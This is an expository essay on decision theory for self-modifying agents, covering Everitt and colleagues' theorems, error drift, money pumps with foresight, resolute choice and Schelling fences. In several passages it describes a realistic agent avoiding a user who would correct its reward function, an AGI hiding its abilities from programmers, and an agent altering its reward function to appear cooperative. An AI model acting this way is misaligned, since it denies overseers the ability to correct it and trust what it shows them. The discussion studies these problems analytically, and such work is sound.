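Both policies take the same action in the world, so the agent expects the same percepts from each. The ignorant formula then assumes that the agent continues with π or σ, which act alike, and does not take the successor's policy into account. The agent is therefore indifferent between all possible successors, including one that plays chess badly and one that damages its own hardware. It may change into any of them or stay as it is, and the theorem does not give a probability for either.

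So naivety by itself allows an agent to ruin itself but gives it no reason to. The outcome depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it picks at random from all computer programs, it will almost certainly pick one that plays chess badly. If it changes only when the change looks strictly better, it will never change.

Hibbard (2012) assumed that second habit, changing only for a strict improvement, when he proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent which values the future realistically will never modify itself. He thought the assumption reasonable because changing takes effort. Everitt and colleagues point out that his statement is also true of ignorant agents. Under his tie-breaking rule, a naive agent in this model is as safe as a sophisticated one, much as trading only for something strictly preferred protected the agent with preference gaps.

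Theorem 16 removes the tie-breaking rule for realistic agents. Suppose the first policy, π₁, maximises realistic value according to the first utility function, u₁. Write R₁ for realistic value by that function. Then for every later policy πₜ that the agent adopts, and every history h that it actually reaches,

R₁(πₜ, h) = R₁(π₁, h).

The proof is by induction. Assume that πₜ is optimal by u₁, and suppose it picked a successor that would do worse than π₁ after some possible percept. Making the same move in the world but picking π₁ as the successor would have had a higher value, which contradicts the assumption. So the successor is also optimal by u₁, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

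A realistic agent may still rewrite itself. It may switch to faster code that makes equally good choices, or adopt a policy that would act terribly only in situations that can no longer arise, such as a chess position that the game has already passed. Everitt and colleagues admit that the claim that a realistic agent performs well is nearly a tautology, since its value function already measures the score they want it to have. The substantial part of the theorem is that the agent's successors remain just as good, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess player hacking the chessboard program to report wins, because that changes the percepts and not the utility function.

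### When a naive agent is useful

An agent's refusal to change its utility function is good only if the original function, u₁, is right. Everitt and colleagues list three cases where this refusal causes problems in a realistic agent. If the designers made a mistake in u₁, the agent will resist correction. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people want, it will prefer to become an agent that has stopped learning. And if they made it sometimes try unpromising actions to explore, it may turn into an agent that doesn't explore.

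A naive agent, which plans as if its preferences will not change, is sometimes the better design. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a small grid world in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function rewards collecting rocks. A user on the grid will correct the function if the agent passes by. A realistic agent foresees that it would then stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. The naive agent plans as if it will collect rocks either way, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It passes by, the user corrects its reward function, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

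This can make the naive agent waste effort, much like Strotz's spendthrift. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. It also doesn't protect its reward function from accidents, since it wouldn't avoid a faulty update any more than a correct one. Which agent is better depends on whether a harmful change or a blocked correction is the greater danger.

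Designers may choose between the two unintentionally, through their training method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods for learning the value of actions from rewards. Q-learning assumes that the action that looks best will come next, while Sarsa uses the action that actually does. In earlier experiments where something outside the agent changed its actions, Sarsa learned to allow for the changes and Q-learning ignored them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) generalises these findings, but also shows that one natural extension of Sarsa behaves like Q-learning, so a method's broad family doesn't determine whether it produces a naive agent.

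### Agents that choose almost perfectly

Theorem 16 requires the first policy to be exactly optimal. It would be natural to suppose that a nearly optimal agent loses almost nothing, but Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, proved that this is false. They kept the model and the realistic way of valuing the future, but allowed the agent's first choice to fall short of the best available value by up to ε. The expected loss from step t onwards, measured at step t, can then be as large as

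min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

This happens because the agent discounts future losses. At step 1, a loss of δ from step t onwards counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent tolerates any discounted loss up to ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The second term caps δ at the maximum possible loss.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound grows tenfold about every 22 steps.

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on |
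|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10, the maximum |

Greater precision delays total failure but does not prevent it. Cutting ε to 0.001 moves it from about step 67 to about step 89. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly but can lose more. If γ is 0.99, the bound takes about 229 steps to grow tenfold and reaches its maximum of 100 at about step 918.

Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to the bound. Each version hands over to the next on a fixed list. With the numbers above, the first 66 versions take the best action, which scores 1, and all later versions take one that scores 0. From step 67 on, the agent loses everything it could have scored. But discounted to step 1, that loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the first version's tolerance of 0.01.

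In the hundred pills example, the first Gandhi valued the end of the chain at −900, whereas the first version of this agent would care little about how its chain ends. The agent's utility function also stays the same throughout, and only how well it chooses drifts. The result is bad only for someone who gives step 67 more weight than the first version does. That could be a person who is alive at step 67 and shares the original utility function, or a designer who cares about the long run and introduced discounting only to make the calculations manageable. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge this and think the second case is likely.

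If there is no discounting (γ = 1) and the process has a fixed end, which keeps the totals finite, the same argument shows that the expected loss never exceeds ε at any step. Strotz's consumer needed a constant discount rate to stick to his plans, but here such a rate lets small mistakes become large ones. The two results are compatible because Strotz's consumer carries out the best plan exactly, so he has no margin of error within which a discounted distant loss could fall.

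The bound describes the worst case and doesn't imply that every imperfect agent will decline this way. It is also an average over possible histories, so the loss can arrive much sooner in an unlucky one. For example, an agent with the same ε and γ could adopt a successor that fails completely from step 2 onwards if a 1-in-1,000 event occurs.

Setting ε to 0 gives Theorem 16 with a simpler proof. Tětek and colleagues add that the theorem then holds with probability one, rather than for every sequence of percepts as in the original. This correction seems unnecessary, because both papers define an agent's beliefs so that every percept has some chance of occurring, which makes the two statements equivalent at any given step.

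### Why errors in knowledge don't compound

An agent can also go wrong when it chooses perfectly but has faulty knowledge. Tětek and colleagues consider three such faults, and for each they find a fixed limit on the loss at every step.

If the agent's utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, again with γ at 0.9, its estimate of any policy's value is off by at most 0.1. It might overrate its own choice by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1, so it can lose up to 0.2. If instead its probabilities for the next percept are off by at most 0.01, it can lose at most about 1.65.

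This agent chooses perfectly by its faulty knowledge. By Theorem 16, its successors will choose perfectly by the same knowledge, so the limits don't grow, and step 67 is no worse than step 1. An agent with an error in its choices can get worse, because it also chooses how its successor will choose, and the successor can be less careful than the agent was.

In the third case, the agent discounts the future more steeply than it should, and the limit on its loss can be large even though it doesn't grow. If the correct discount factor γ is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, it can lose about 87 out of a possible 100. For example, suppose it can have either the full score for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and the full score forever after. It would choose the first option, because at its rate of discounting the first seven steps contain just over half of the total value.

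When one agent has all four faults, the limits for each are added together, and only the part due to imperfect choice grows. Tětek and colleagues don't know whether an agent aware of its own margin of error would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. The awareness might not help, since the agent would reason about it with the same imperfect methods.

### Can an agent compare its successors?

All these results assume that the agent can work out, exactly or nearly, what each possible successor would achieve. Later work gives several reasons to doubt this.

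Moser and colleagues proved that no automatic test can accept all genuine improvements and nothing else. Their proof needs only a simple score, which is 1 if a program eventually outputs 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a perfect test existed and the current program scored 0. Someone could then write a new program that runs the test on itself, outputs 0 if the test accepts it, and outputs 1 if the test rejects it. The test would therefore either accept a program that is no improvement or reject one that is.

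Adding randomness to the test doesn't help. If a test that tosses coins were right at least two thirds of the time on every program, a computer could simulate every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority answer. That would be a perfect test, which can't exist. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to write a program that the test gets wrong, but such a program still exists.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids this problem by rewriting itself only after it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Such a program never accepts a bad change, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many good ones. These results concern what a test can guarantee for every possible program, including programs written to defeat it, so an agent might still judge ordinary successors well. The exactly optimal agent of Theorem 16 is an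 idealisation, so the theorem about small errors is more relevant to a real machine.

An agent that relies on proofs also has to trust its successor's proofs, which is difficult because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. If a system can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable in that system, then the system can already prove the statement. A system that trusted all its own proofs could therefore prove anything, including contradictions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way once agents can reason about themselves, and it proposes two that don't. The agents in the self-modification theorems avoid this problem because the model gives them the value of every successor.

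Real agents must estimate those values from limited experience. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) treats self-modification as a change in the set of prediction rules that a learner can express. A learner with a very flexible set of rules can fit its past data perfectly and still predict badly. The usual guarantee is that enough data will probably lead to a small error, whatever the data are like. The paper proves that this guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of all the rules the agent could ever reach. An agent that keeps taking whichever change scores best on the evidence so far may exceed any such limit, even though each change looks like an improvement.

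### Changes that come with something attached

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent can always take the same action in the world without changing itself. They consider their assumption of unlimited self-modification cautious, because an agent with fewer ways to change has fewer ways to go wrong. That is true of an agent that can make fewer changes, but not of one that can't avoid a change. Hammond's potential addict, for example, would take the drug once and stop if he could keep his old preferences, but taking it changes them.

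The proof of Theorem 16 depends on this freedom, because it compares making a move and changing into a bad successor with making the same move and not changing. If the move is only available together with the change, a realistic agent may accept a successor that does somewhat worse by u₁, provided the move is valuable enough to make up for it.

The consequences are more serious for the ignorant agent. Under Theorem 15, it is indifferent to changing itself and might ruin itself by accident, but it is indifferent only because a change brings no benefit of its own. In the pill model, somebody pays the same agent to change, which violates modification independence. The naive agent counts the payment but ignores what its successor will do, so it takes the first step whenever the payment exceeds the drawbacks it can see.

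*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives two more ways the assumption can fail. If others can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. And if the user reacts to changes in the reward function, a realistic agent may change it just to learn from the reaction.

The theorems also assume that each version of the agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every history, so each version's preferences are complete and transitive. The theorems therefore prove that an agent can come to harm through naivety, or through small errors in its choices, even if its preferences have no cycles or gaps, so making its preferences coherent would not be enough to make it safe from its own modifications.

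The theorems prove nothing about agents whose preferences have cycles or gaps. If preferences are cyclic, there may be no best policy, and then Theorem 16 doesn't apply to any agent. If they are incomplete, a successor can be no worse than the original policy without being as good, so the proof can't show that value stays equal from one version to the next. The chain from (10, 0) to (3, 0) was made of such steps. Whether a realistic agent with preference gaps would have some weaker guarantee is an open question in this model. Petersen's theorem about plans comes closest to an answer, but it doesn't cover an agent that can pick its next utility function.

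## Does looking ahead or keeping to a plan stop the drift?

The naive agent in the pill model takes all hundred pills. Sophisticated choice and resolute choice can each stop the drift, but only under conditions that a self-modifying agent may not meet.

### Waiting for the last five pills

Suppose the agent knows that it will be offered a pill exactly one hundred times, even if it refuses some. As before, every version of the agent values taking d more pills at d − d²/10, in millions of dollars.

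A sophisticated agent starts from the last offer. Whichever version receives that offer will accept it, since one pill is worth 0.9. The version that receives the offer before it therefore expects to take one pill later, whatever it does now. Accepting would make two pills, worth 1.6, so it accepts as well. In general, a version that expects to take n pills later gains

0.9 − 0.2n

by also taking one now. This is positive if n is 4 or less and negative if n is 5 or more. The agent will therefore take the last five pills and refuse all the earlier ones, because any of those would be a sixth. It refuses ninety-five times, takes five pills, and V₀ gets the 2.5 it wanted.

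The agent has to wait because if it takes a pill early, the changed version will still have offers to come. If the agent took the first five pills, V₅ would wait for the last five offers and take those too. The total would be ten pills, which V₀ values at 0.

Suppose that a refusal ends the offers, so the agent can't wait, and that a version refuses when it is indifferent. With nine or fewer offers left, the agent takes them all, because any number of pills below ten is better than none. With ten left it refuses, because taking one would lead to ten pills, which are worth 0, the same as none. With eleven left it takes one, knowing that its successor will refuse the next. This pattern repeats every ten offers. If there are 95 offers, V₀ gets five pills, for a value of 2.5. If there are 99, it gets nine pills, for a value of 0.9, and if there are 100, it refuses the first pill. It never gets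 less than 0, since it can always refuse at once.

The agent must also know which offer is the last. Suppose refusals don't end the offers, and after the hundredth offer the buyer unexpectedly returns with a hundred more. The agent, now at V₅, reasons as it did at V₀ and again takes the last five. After a third series it has taken fifteen pills, worth −7.5 by V₀, and twenty series would take it to V₁₀₀. If the offers never end, the agent can't use backward induction, because that starts from the last offer.

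The number of offers also matters to the man who can live as a scholar (V1), a merchant (V2) or a politician (V3). Suppose he will get two offers and a refusal ends the series. As a scholar, he foresees that if he became a merchant he would take the second offer and become a politician, the life the scholar likes least, so he refuses the first. With three offers, as before, he can safely become a merchant. In general, he switches once if the number of offers is odd and never if it is even. If he expects three offers but discovers after becoming a merchant that there are four, he ends up a politician. But if refusing only postpones an offer, he can wait for the last one and become a merchant however many there are.

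### A money pump that catches agents with foresight

Repeated offers help the scholar but ruin an agent whose own preferences are cyclic. Foresight stops the standard money pump, but not every money pump. Many philosophers concluded that it would stop them all, but Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a counterexample he found in 1997.

The agent again holds A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The dealer makes the standard pump's offers (C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B), but he repeats any offer the agent refuses. He makes three offers in all, including repeats.

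The agent will accept the last offer whatever it holds, because it always prefers the next option to the one it has. If it holds C at the second offer, accepting leads to A⁻ and refusing leads to B, so it accepts. If it still holds A, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, so it also accepts. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to A⁻, and refusing it leads to B. The agent prefers A⁻, so it makes all three trades and pays for what it already had.

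Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with any number of offers. An agent that expects to make m trades later can make m + 1 by accepting now. That takes it one step further round the cycle, which it always prefers. The scholar avoids this because his ranking, with one switch best and two worst, has no cycle.

This argument relies on predicting what the agent would do after a mistake. If accepting the first offer is right, then refusing it is an error, and an agent that has made one error has some reason to expect others. Gustafsson shows how this can block the money pump. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepted the first offer, it would then choose badly and end with C, whereas if it refused, it would end with B. It should then refuse. Accepting would be irrational, so the bad choices it predicts would come only after an irrational move. To exclude such predictions, one must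 assume that a rational agent would keep trusting itself even after acting irrationally.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that doesn't need this assumption. The agent again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the series.

```
Offer 1: pay to keep A ---- accept ----> A⁻
   |
 refuse
   |
Offer 2: swap A for B ----- accept ----> B
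   |
 refuse
   |
Offer 3: swap A for C ----- accept ----> C
   |
 refuse
   |
   A
```

At offer 3 the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. So at offer 2 it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. That leaves it choosing between A⁻ and B at offer 1, and it takes A⁻. It has paid to keep something it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

In this tree, the move that backward induction recommends always ends the series, so the argument requires the agent to stay rational, and to trust itself to do so, only at points it can reach by rational choices. Suppose refusing offer 1 is rational. Then the agent still trusts itself at offer 2. If refusing offer 2 were also rational, it would expect to take C at offer 3. But it prefers B to C, so refusing offer 2 is irrational and it will take B. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to B, which the agent likes less than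 A⁻, so refusing offer 1 is irrational too.

The price can be large. Suppose the agent would prefer each option in its cycle to the next even if the preferred option cost a cent more, however much both already cost. A dealer could then line up about a hundred million offers, with the last costing one cent and each earlier offer costing a cent more than the one after it. The agent would accept the first offer, which is to keep A for $1,000,000.02.

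An agent without foresight would keep its money. A myopic agent refuses to pay for A, refuses B because it prefers A, and accepts C because it prefers C to A. A naive agent that follows Gustafsson's rule for cyclic preferences never aims for A⁻ and ends with B or C. So for an agent with cyclic preferences, switching from naive to sophisticated choice can cause a loss as well as prevent one.

### Does the loss show that something is wrong with the agent?

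The agent can't secure A at offer 1, because it can't make its later self refuse C, so one might defend paying as the best it can do. Gustafsson agrees that the first choice is reasonable given the agent's preferences. He blames the preferences, because their cyclic structure prevents the agent from securing A.

Rabinowicz doubts that being exploitable proves even this much. He compares the agent to someone who thinks she has a one-in-five chance of being brainwashed. Brainwashing would make her give a certain claim a probability of ½, though she now thinks ¾ would still be right. A bookmaker sells her two bets that she considers fair. One costs $1 and pays $5 if she is brainwashed. The other costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, with a refund if she isn't brainwashed. If she is brainwashed, he buys the second bet back for $10, which she then considers fair. She loses $1 whether or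 not she is brainwashed.

She could foresee all this and refuse the first two bets. But if the bookmaker will make his later offer anyway, refusing now won't stop her brainwashed self from accepting it. If he adds a small bonus to each bet, she does best to take them all. Rabinowicz thinks her distrust of her later judgement may still be well founded. He doesn't think bad consequences alone can make an attitude irrational, because an attitude also has grounds.

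He admits that an agent with cyclic preferences differs because it doesn't expect its preferences to get worse. The comparison fits Gandhi better, since the original Gandhi expects the Gandhi at 95% to judge badly by the original's present standards. An agent can also lose by disagreeing with its successors even if its own preferences have no fault.

### An AI that rewrites its own impatience

An agent that can rewrite itself could use its foresight to change what its successors will want. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) consider this option for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Their agent discounts rewards by the same formula as in Evans and colleagues' example, and its preference reverses in the same way. On Monday it values a reward of 16 on Tuesday at 8 and a reward of 30 on Wednesday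 at 10, so it wants its later self to wait. On Tuesday it values the first reward at 16 and the second at only 15, so it no longer wants to wait.

The agent can prevent this by changing its own formula so that it keeps ranking future rewards as it does now. The new formula divides each reward by 1 + t + m, where t is the number of days until the reward and m is the number of days since the change. If the agent makes the change on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1, and the rewards are again worth 8 and 10.

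A naive agent would see nothing to fix. Timing also matters, because an agent that first makes the change on Tuesday keeps its preference for the 16.

Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why even an AI with foresight might not make the change. Its creators may have prevented it from editing its utility function, or it may dislike changing itself. It might put off the change to hide its abilities from its programmers, or to avoid losing even a few nanoseconds in a race for resources. With travel near the speed of light, different observers would count different numbers of days since the change. The AI might also control its later self in another way, such as by making it less intelligent or less well informed. The later self would then know that its predecessor had better judgment, and might follow the old plan for that reason. Miller and Yampolskiy note that this is dangerous, since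 a less capable self may make poor decisions.

They also claim that an AI whose utility function emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting the future are. This is less convincing, because we can't learn much about which discount functions a training process tends to produce by counting the mathematically possible ones.

### The case for keeping to a plan

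McClennen, the main defender of resolute choice, thinks that sophisticated agents pay too much for their safety, because a plan they rule out would sometimes have been better for them whatever happened. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example based on an urn of ninety balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes betting at unknown odds. With small dollar amounts in place of Jaffray's symbols, it has these options:

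- It can take $1, plus $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. Its chance of the $100 is exactly one third, whatever the mix of black and yellow.
- It can see the coin first and then choose a bet. Red pays $100 with no bonus. The alternative is black after heads or yellow after tails, which pays $100 plus a certain $2.

Seeing the coin and then avoiding red wins the $100 in the same cases as the first option, and always pays $1 more. But once the coin has landed heads, black is a bet at unknown odds, and the agent prefers red enough to give up the $2 for it. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would choose red, so it takes the first option and gives up a guaranteed $1, even though its dislike of unknown odds never changed.

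A resolute agent sees the coin, avoids red and gets the extra dollar. McClennen thinks of this as cooperation between an agent's present and future selves. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, he holds that the later self has an incentive to honour the earlier one's resolve when doing so gives the best outcome for the selves together. Suppose that Hammond's potential addict, after one dose, would rather stop there than never have taken the drug. Both his selves then prefer stopping after one dose to abstaining, which is what a sophisticated addict settles for.

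Jaffray wants a method that a computer could carry out. If the first self chose the best whole plan and imposed it, the computer might have to compare an unmanageable number of plans, and later selves might not obey. He therefore tries weaker kinds of cooperation. A plan is dominated if another plan never pays less and sometimes pays more. In the weakest version, each self promises just to avoid steps that appear only in dominated plans. The computer removes those steps from the tree and solves the rest by backward induction. This prevents money pumps, but the selves can still combine steps from different undominated plans into a dominated one.

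A stronger version keeps a set of complete undominated plans. It works back from the end of the tree and lets each self choose among those plans by its own preferences, so the final plan is always undominated. Expecting every self to accept any sacrifice seems unrealistic, so Jaffray also lets each self refuse a plan that is worse for it, by more than a fixed amount, than the best it could otherwise get. The procedure can then fail, because every plan may have some self that refuses it.

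In the pill model, if V₀ takes the first five pills and resolves to stop, V₅ must sacrifice another five that it values at 2.5 to keep to that plan. Jaffray expects selves to cooperate partly because they share interests and can't hide their intentions from one another, but his agent's tastes never change. As an agent's values drift, its versions share fewer interests, which gives them less reason to cooperate.

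### Does an old plan give a reason to act?

Gustafsson finds six accounts of how a resolute agent keeps to its plan, and rejects them all. On the simplest, the agent acts against its preference at the time, which he considers irrational because the agent's preferences already include everything it cares about. A defender might say that the addict should stop after one dose because that is better than abstaining, which is what he would have done without the plan. Gustafsson replies that after the dose, the addict can no longer abstain. The addict can only stop or become addicted, and now prefers addiction.

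On two other accounts, adopting the plan changes the agent, either by making it prefer the plan or by making it unable to do anything else. Gustafsson counts the need to change cyclic preferences as a point against them, as he does in his reply to Nozick. He also thinks people can clearly still abandon a plan they have made. And if adopting a plan did change the agent, the decision tree should show adopting it as a separate option, which the original money pump doesn't include.

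An agent could instead care about keeping to its plans or about not being exploited. Some writers treat this as a preference about its own preferences, and others build it into the outcomes, so that C becomes "C after breaking my plan". Gustafsson asks why anyone would care about this for its own sake. At offer 3, the agent's original reasons for planning to keep A have lapsed, and having made the plan isn't a further reason to keep it. An agent might also use its plan only to break ties, as the rules for crossing preference gaps do, but that wouldn't stop V₅.

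All this assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that what an agent should do depends only on what it can still reach. The principle is persuasive for a single choice, since having paid for a ticket is a poor reason to sit through a bad concert. McClennen rejects it because agents who follow it can end up with less by their own standards, as in the urn example. Gustafsson judges each choice by what it can still achieve, whereas McClennen also judges the whole course of action, and neither can refute the other without assuming his own standard.

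Rabinowicz agrees with McClennen that people can influence their later choices by making plans and that this ability is useful, but he denies that rationality requires it. He compares one person's successive selves to a wife and husband who share their assets but spend separately. A dealer can exploit the couple's disagreements even though each spouse chooses sensibly. The family would do better with more coordination, but neither spouse is irrational for lacking it, and he thinks the same is true of successive selves.

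He favours a compromise called wise choice, which he introduced in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* and returned to in *Between Sophistication and Resolution* (2020). A wise agent considers only plans it expects to carry out if it adopts them. It looks ahead like a sophisticated agent, but its forecast includes how adopting the plan will affect its later choices. An agent with strong self-control can therefore choose from more plans than one with weak self-control. This account seems the most useful for predicting behaviour, because it treats an agent's willpower as a fact to discover.

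### Gains and losses compared

The table shows how good each outcome is by the agent's starting preferences. In the pill cases, the numbers are V₀'s values in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pill offers; refusing doesn't end them | Takes all 100: −900 | Takes the last 5: +2.5 | Takes 5: +2.5 |
| 100 pill offers; refusing ends them | Takes all 100: −900 | Takes none: 0 | Takes 5: +2.5 |
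| Hammond's potential addict | Becomes addicted (worst) | Abstains (second best) | Stops after one dose (best) |
| Scholar with two offers; refusing ends them | Becomes a politician (worst) and pays 2 | Stays a scholar and pays nothing | Becomes a merchant (best) and pays 1 |
| Jaffray's urn | One-third chance of $100 | The same chance, plus $1 | The same chance, plus $2 |
| Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's money pump | Ends with B or C and pays nothing | Pays to keep A | Ends with A, B or C and pays nothing |

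The resolute agent does at least as well as the sophisticated one in every row where the agent can rank the outcomes, and it avoids paying in the last row. But these results assume that every later version of the agent carries out the plan.

### When the agent can rewrite its resolve

A resolve is part of the agent, so a self-modifying agent can change it too. V₅ could gain 2.5 from five more pills, so it would give up almost that much to delete a rule that made it stop. It could also lose the rule by accident, if a pill that made it less reluctant to murder made it less committed to its promises too.

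Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gandhi swears to take only five pills, and that breaking his oath would feel as bad to him as losing $3 million. V₅ could gain only $2.5 million by breaking it, so he would keep it. But if each pill also makes him 5% less troubled by a broken oath, breaking it would feel to V₅ like losing only about $2.3 million, so he would take the sixth pill. The oath would bind V₅ only if breaking it felt at least as bad to V₀ as losing about $3.2 million.

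Self-modification can also strengthen a resolve. Gustafsson objected that an agent in the original money pump can't change its preferences or remove its later options, but a program that can edit itself may be able to do either. How much this helps depends on the offers. If there are a hundred offers and refusing a pill ends them, a sophisticated V₀ would get nothing without a lock, so a lock that stopped it after five pills would be worth 2.5 to it. If refusing doesn't end the offers, it can get the same 2.5 by waiting, so the lock is worth nothing to it. A naive V₀ wouldn't give up anything for the lock in either case.

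In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander recommends that Gandhi set a limit in advance. Such a limit, called a Schelling fence, is an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line and that an agent commits to defending. It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate on a choice that stands out. Alexander also describes a computer-game player who always prefers ten more minutes to stopping. But if midnight is the only limit he could believe in, playing past it probably means playing all night, which is bad enough to make him stop. Similarly, V₅ would stop if it thought a sixth pill would lead to all the rest, because it values taking the remaining ninety-five at −807.5.

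V₅ has to believe that passing the fence would lead to disaster, and sometimes that belief would be false. If a sophisticated agent knows that there are exactly one hundred offers and that refusing doesn't end them, it can work out that V₆ would wait for the last five, so passing the fence wouldn't lead to disaster. If the offers have no known end, backward induction can't rule the disaster out. A fence is therefore most useful where looking ahead gives no clear answer, though V₅ still needs enough foresight to fear what its successors will do.

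It also needs a reason to defend this particular fence. Alexander notes that the Gandhi at 95% will be eager to set up his own fence at 90%. If V₅ thinks it could hold a later fence, it has no disaster to fear and gains 2.5 by moving the fence. Choosing a round time such as midnight may help, because no later time stands out as clearly.

Gustafsson describes a similar problem for an agent with ordinary preferences. The agent receives an endless series of offers, each of which adds to its money, but if it accepts them all, it must return everything and pay a fee. It wants to stop somewhere, but no stopping point is special, so any reason for choosing one will seem arbitrary once the agent gets there. Gustafsson tentatively suggests refusing the first offer. Alexander thinks it would be odd for Gandhi to refuse the first pill, which is almost a free million dollars, and would rather make an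 arbitrary limit strong enough that Gandhi keeps to it.

If Gandhi doesn't trust his oath, Alexander suggests that he give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. This arrangement has the advantage that the pills don't change the friend. But it works only if V₅ values the possessions more than the 2.5 it could gain, and things that only a committed pacifist would treasure may not be enough. The friend must also refuse to return the possessions early, even if V₅ offers a share of the next five million dollars.

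## By whose standard is the end of the chain worse?

If Gandhi's friend will destroy Gandhi's possessions should he take a sixth pill, the friend is enforcing the first Gandhi's values against those of the later ones. The chain of a hundred pills looks like a disaster because its end is worth −900 under V₀, but the same outcome is good under V₁₀₀. Calling the end a loss requires a standard, and an agent whose values change has several. An agent with cyclic preferences has only one set of preferences, but that set may contradict itself so badly that it seems to supply no standard.

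### An apple worth both $1 and $2

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, imagines an agent that is always indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Suppose it has four apples and no money. It will sell all four for $1 each and buy two back for $2 each, which leaves it with two apples. It will also make the reverse trades, selling two apples for $2 each and buying four for $1 each.

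The agent can reach any other bundle in the same way, as long as it can borrow what it lacks. To gain a apples and d dollars, it buys 2a + d apples at $1 and sells a + d apples at $2 (a negative purchase is a sale, and vice versa). It is happy with every trade, so Grace concludes that it is implicitly indifferent between all bundles. The inconsistency can also spread to other goods. If the agent values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction, though she isn't sure that every inconsistency spreads this far.

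Suppose the agent considers repairing its preferences. If it values every result equally, it has no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent. Grace raises the same doubt about ordinary money pumps. Gustafsson's recruit ends with the contract he started with and $60 less, but he judged each of his three swaps worth paying for. It is unclear why he should reform because of the overall loss and ignore those three judgments.

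In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) also defends a view that seems to conflict with this position, namely that coherence arguments imply a push on advanced AI towards consistently pursuing goals. Grace gives the example of a creature that values red balls inconsistently against blue ones. It behaves much like a creature that always values a red ball at twelve blue ones, but is a little more wasteful. Similarly, a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities wastes effort starting and cancelling projects. The two positions are compatible if waste makes inconsistent agents less effective without giving them a reason, by their own standards, to change.

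Philosophers also disagree about whether beliefs ought to be consistent. According to Daoust (2020), John Broome is convinced that we ought to be consistent but can't find a satisfactory argument for it, while Niko Kolodny has argued that there is no reason to be.

### What every repair agrees on

Defenders of money-pump arguments reply that the agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that a strictly better one was available. They don't need to know how the agent should resolve its inconsistency, because they think the result is bad however it does so.

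The apple example provides a test of this. The obvious fix is to choose one price for an apple, somewhere from $1 to $2. The table shows how many dollars the agent gains or loses by moving from four apples to each of four other bundles.

| Final bundle | If an apple is worth $1 | If an apple is worth $2 | Verdict across all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two apples | −2 | −4 | Always worse |
| Two apples and $2 | 0 | −2 | Never better |
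| Two apples and $3 | +1 | −1 | Depends on the repair |
| Two apples and $5 | +3 | +1 | Always better |

Any price between $1 and $2 gives a result between the two columns. The reply therefore works for the first bundle but fails for the third, where the agent's preferences don't determine whether it has lost.

The first row also shows a weakness in Grace's argument. An agent that likes apples presumably prefers four apples to two when it compares them directly. Grace infers that it is indifferent between them by linking several indifferences, but that inference needs transitivity, which this agent's preferences lack. She could answer that the direct comparison has no more authority than the trades. That seems logically right, but the direct comparison is the only one of these judgements that every repair preserves.

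The same test gives mixed results for other cycles. The recruit could repair his three preferences by reversing any one of them. On every repair, having contract A and $60 less is worse than having A. But if he had made only the first swap, from A to C, and made it for free, he would be better off on two repairs and worse off on the third, so only the fee is a loss on every repair. Quinn's self-torturer could keep his weekly preferences and conclude that the top setting with $10 million is best, or he could keep his preference for the bottom setting over the top one. He is worse off on every repair only if he returns to the bottom setting by paying more than he has won.

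All this assumes that every repair keeps the preference for more money. A participant in one online discussion of money pumps pointed out that an agent could keep its cycle and stop minding the fees. Another agreed, but valued money-pump arguments as a guide to which preferences can survive among agents that would exploit them. The first then doubted that AI systems face the selection pressures that made people partly coherent. Not minding the fees protects the agent from criticism, but it still runs out of money.

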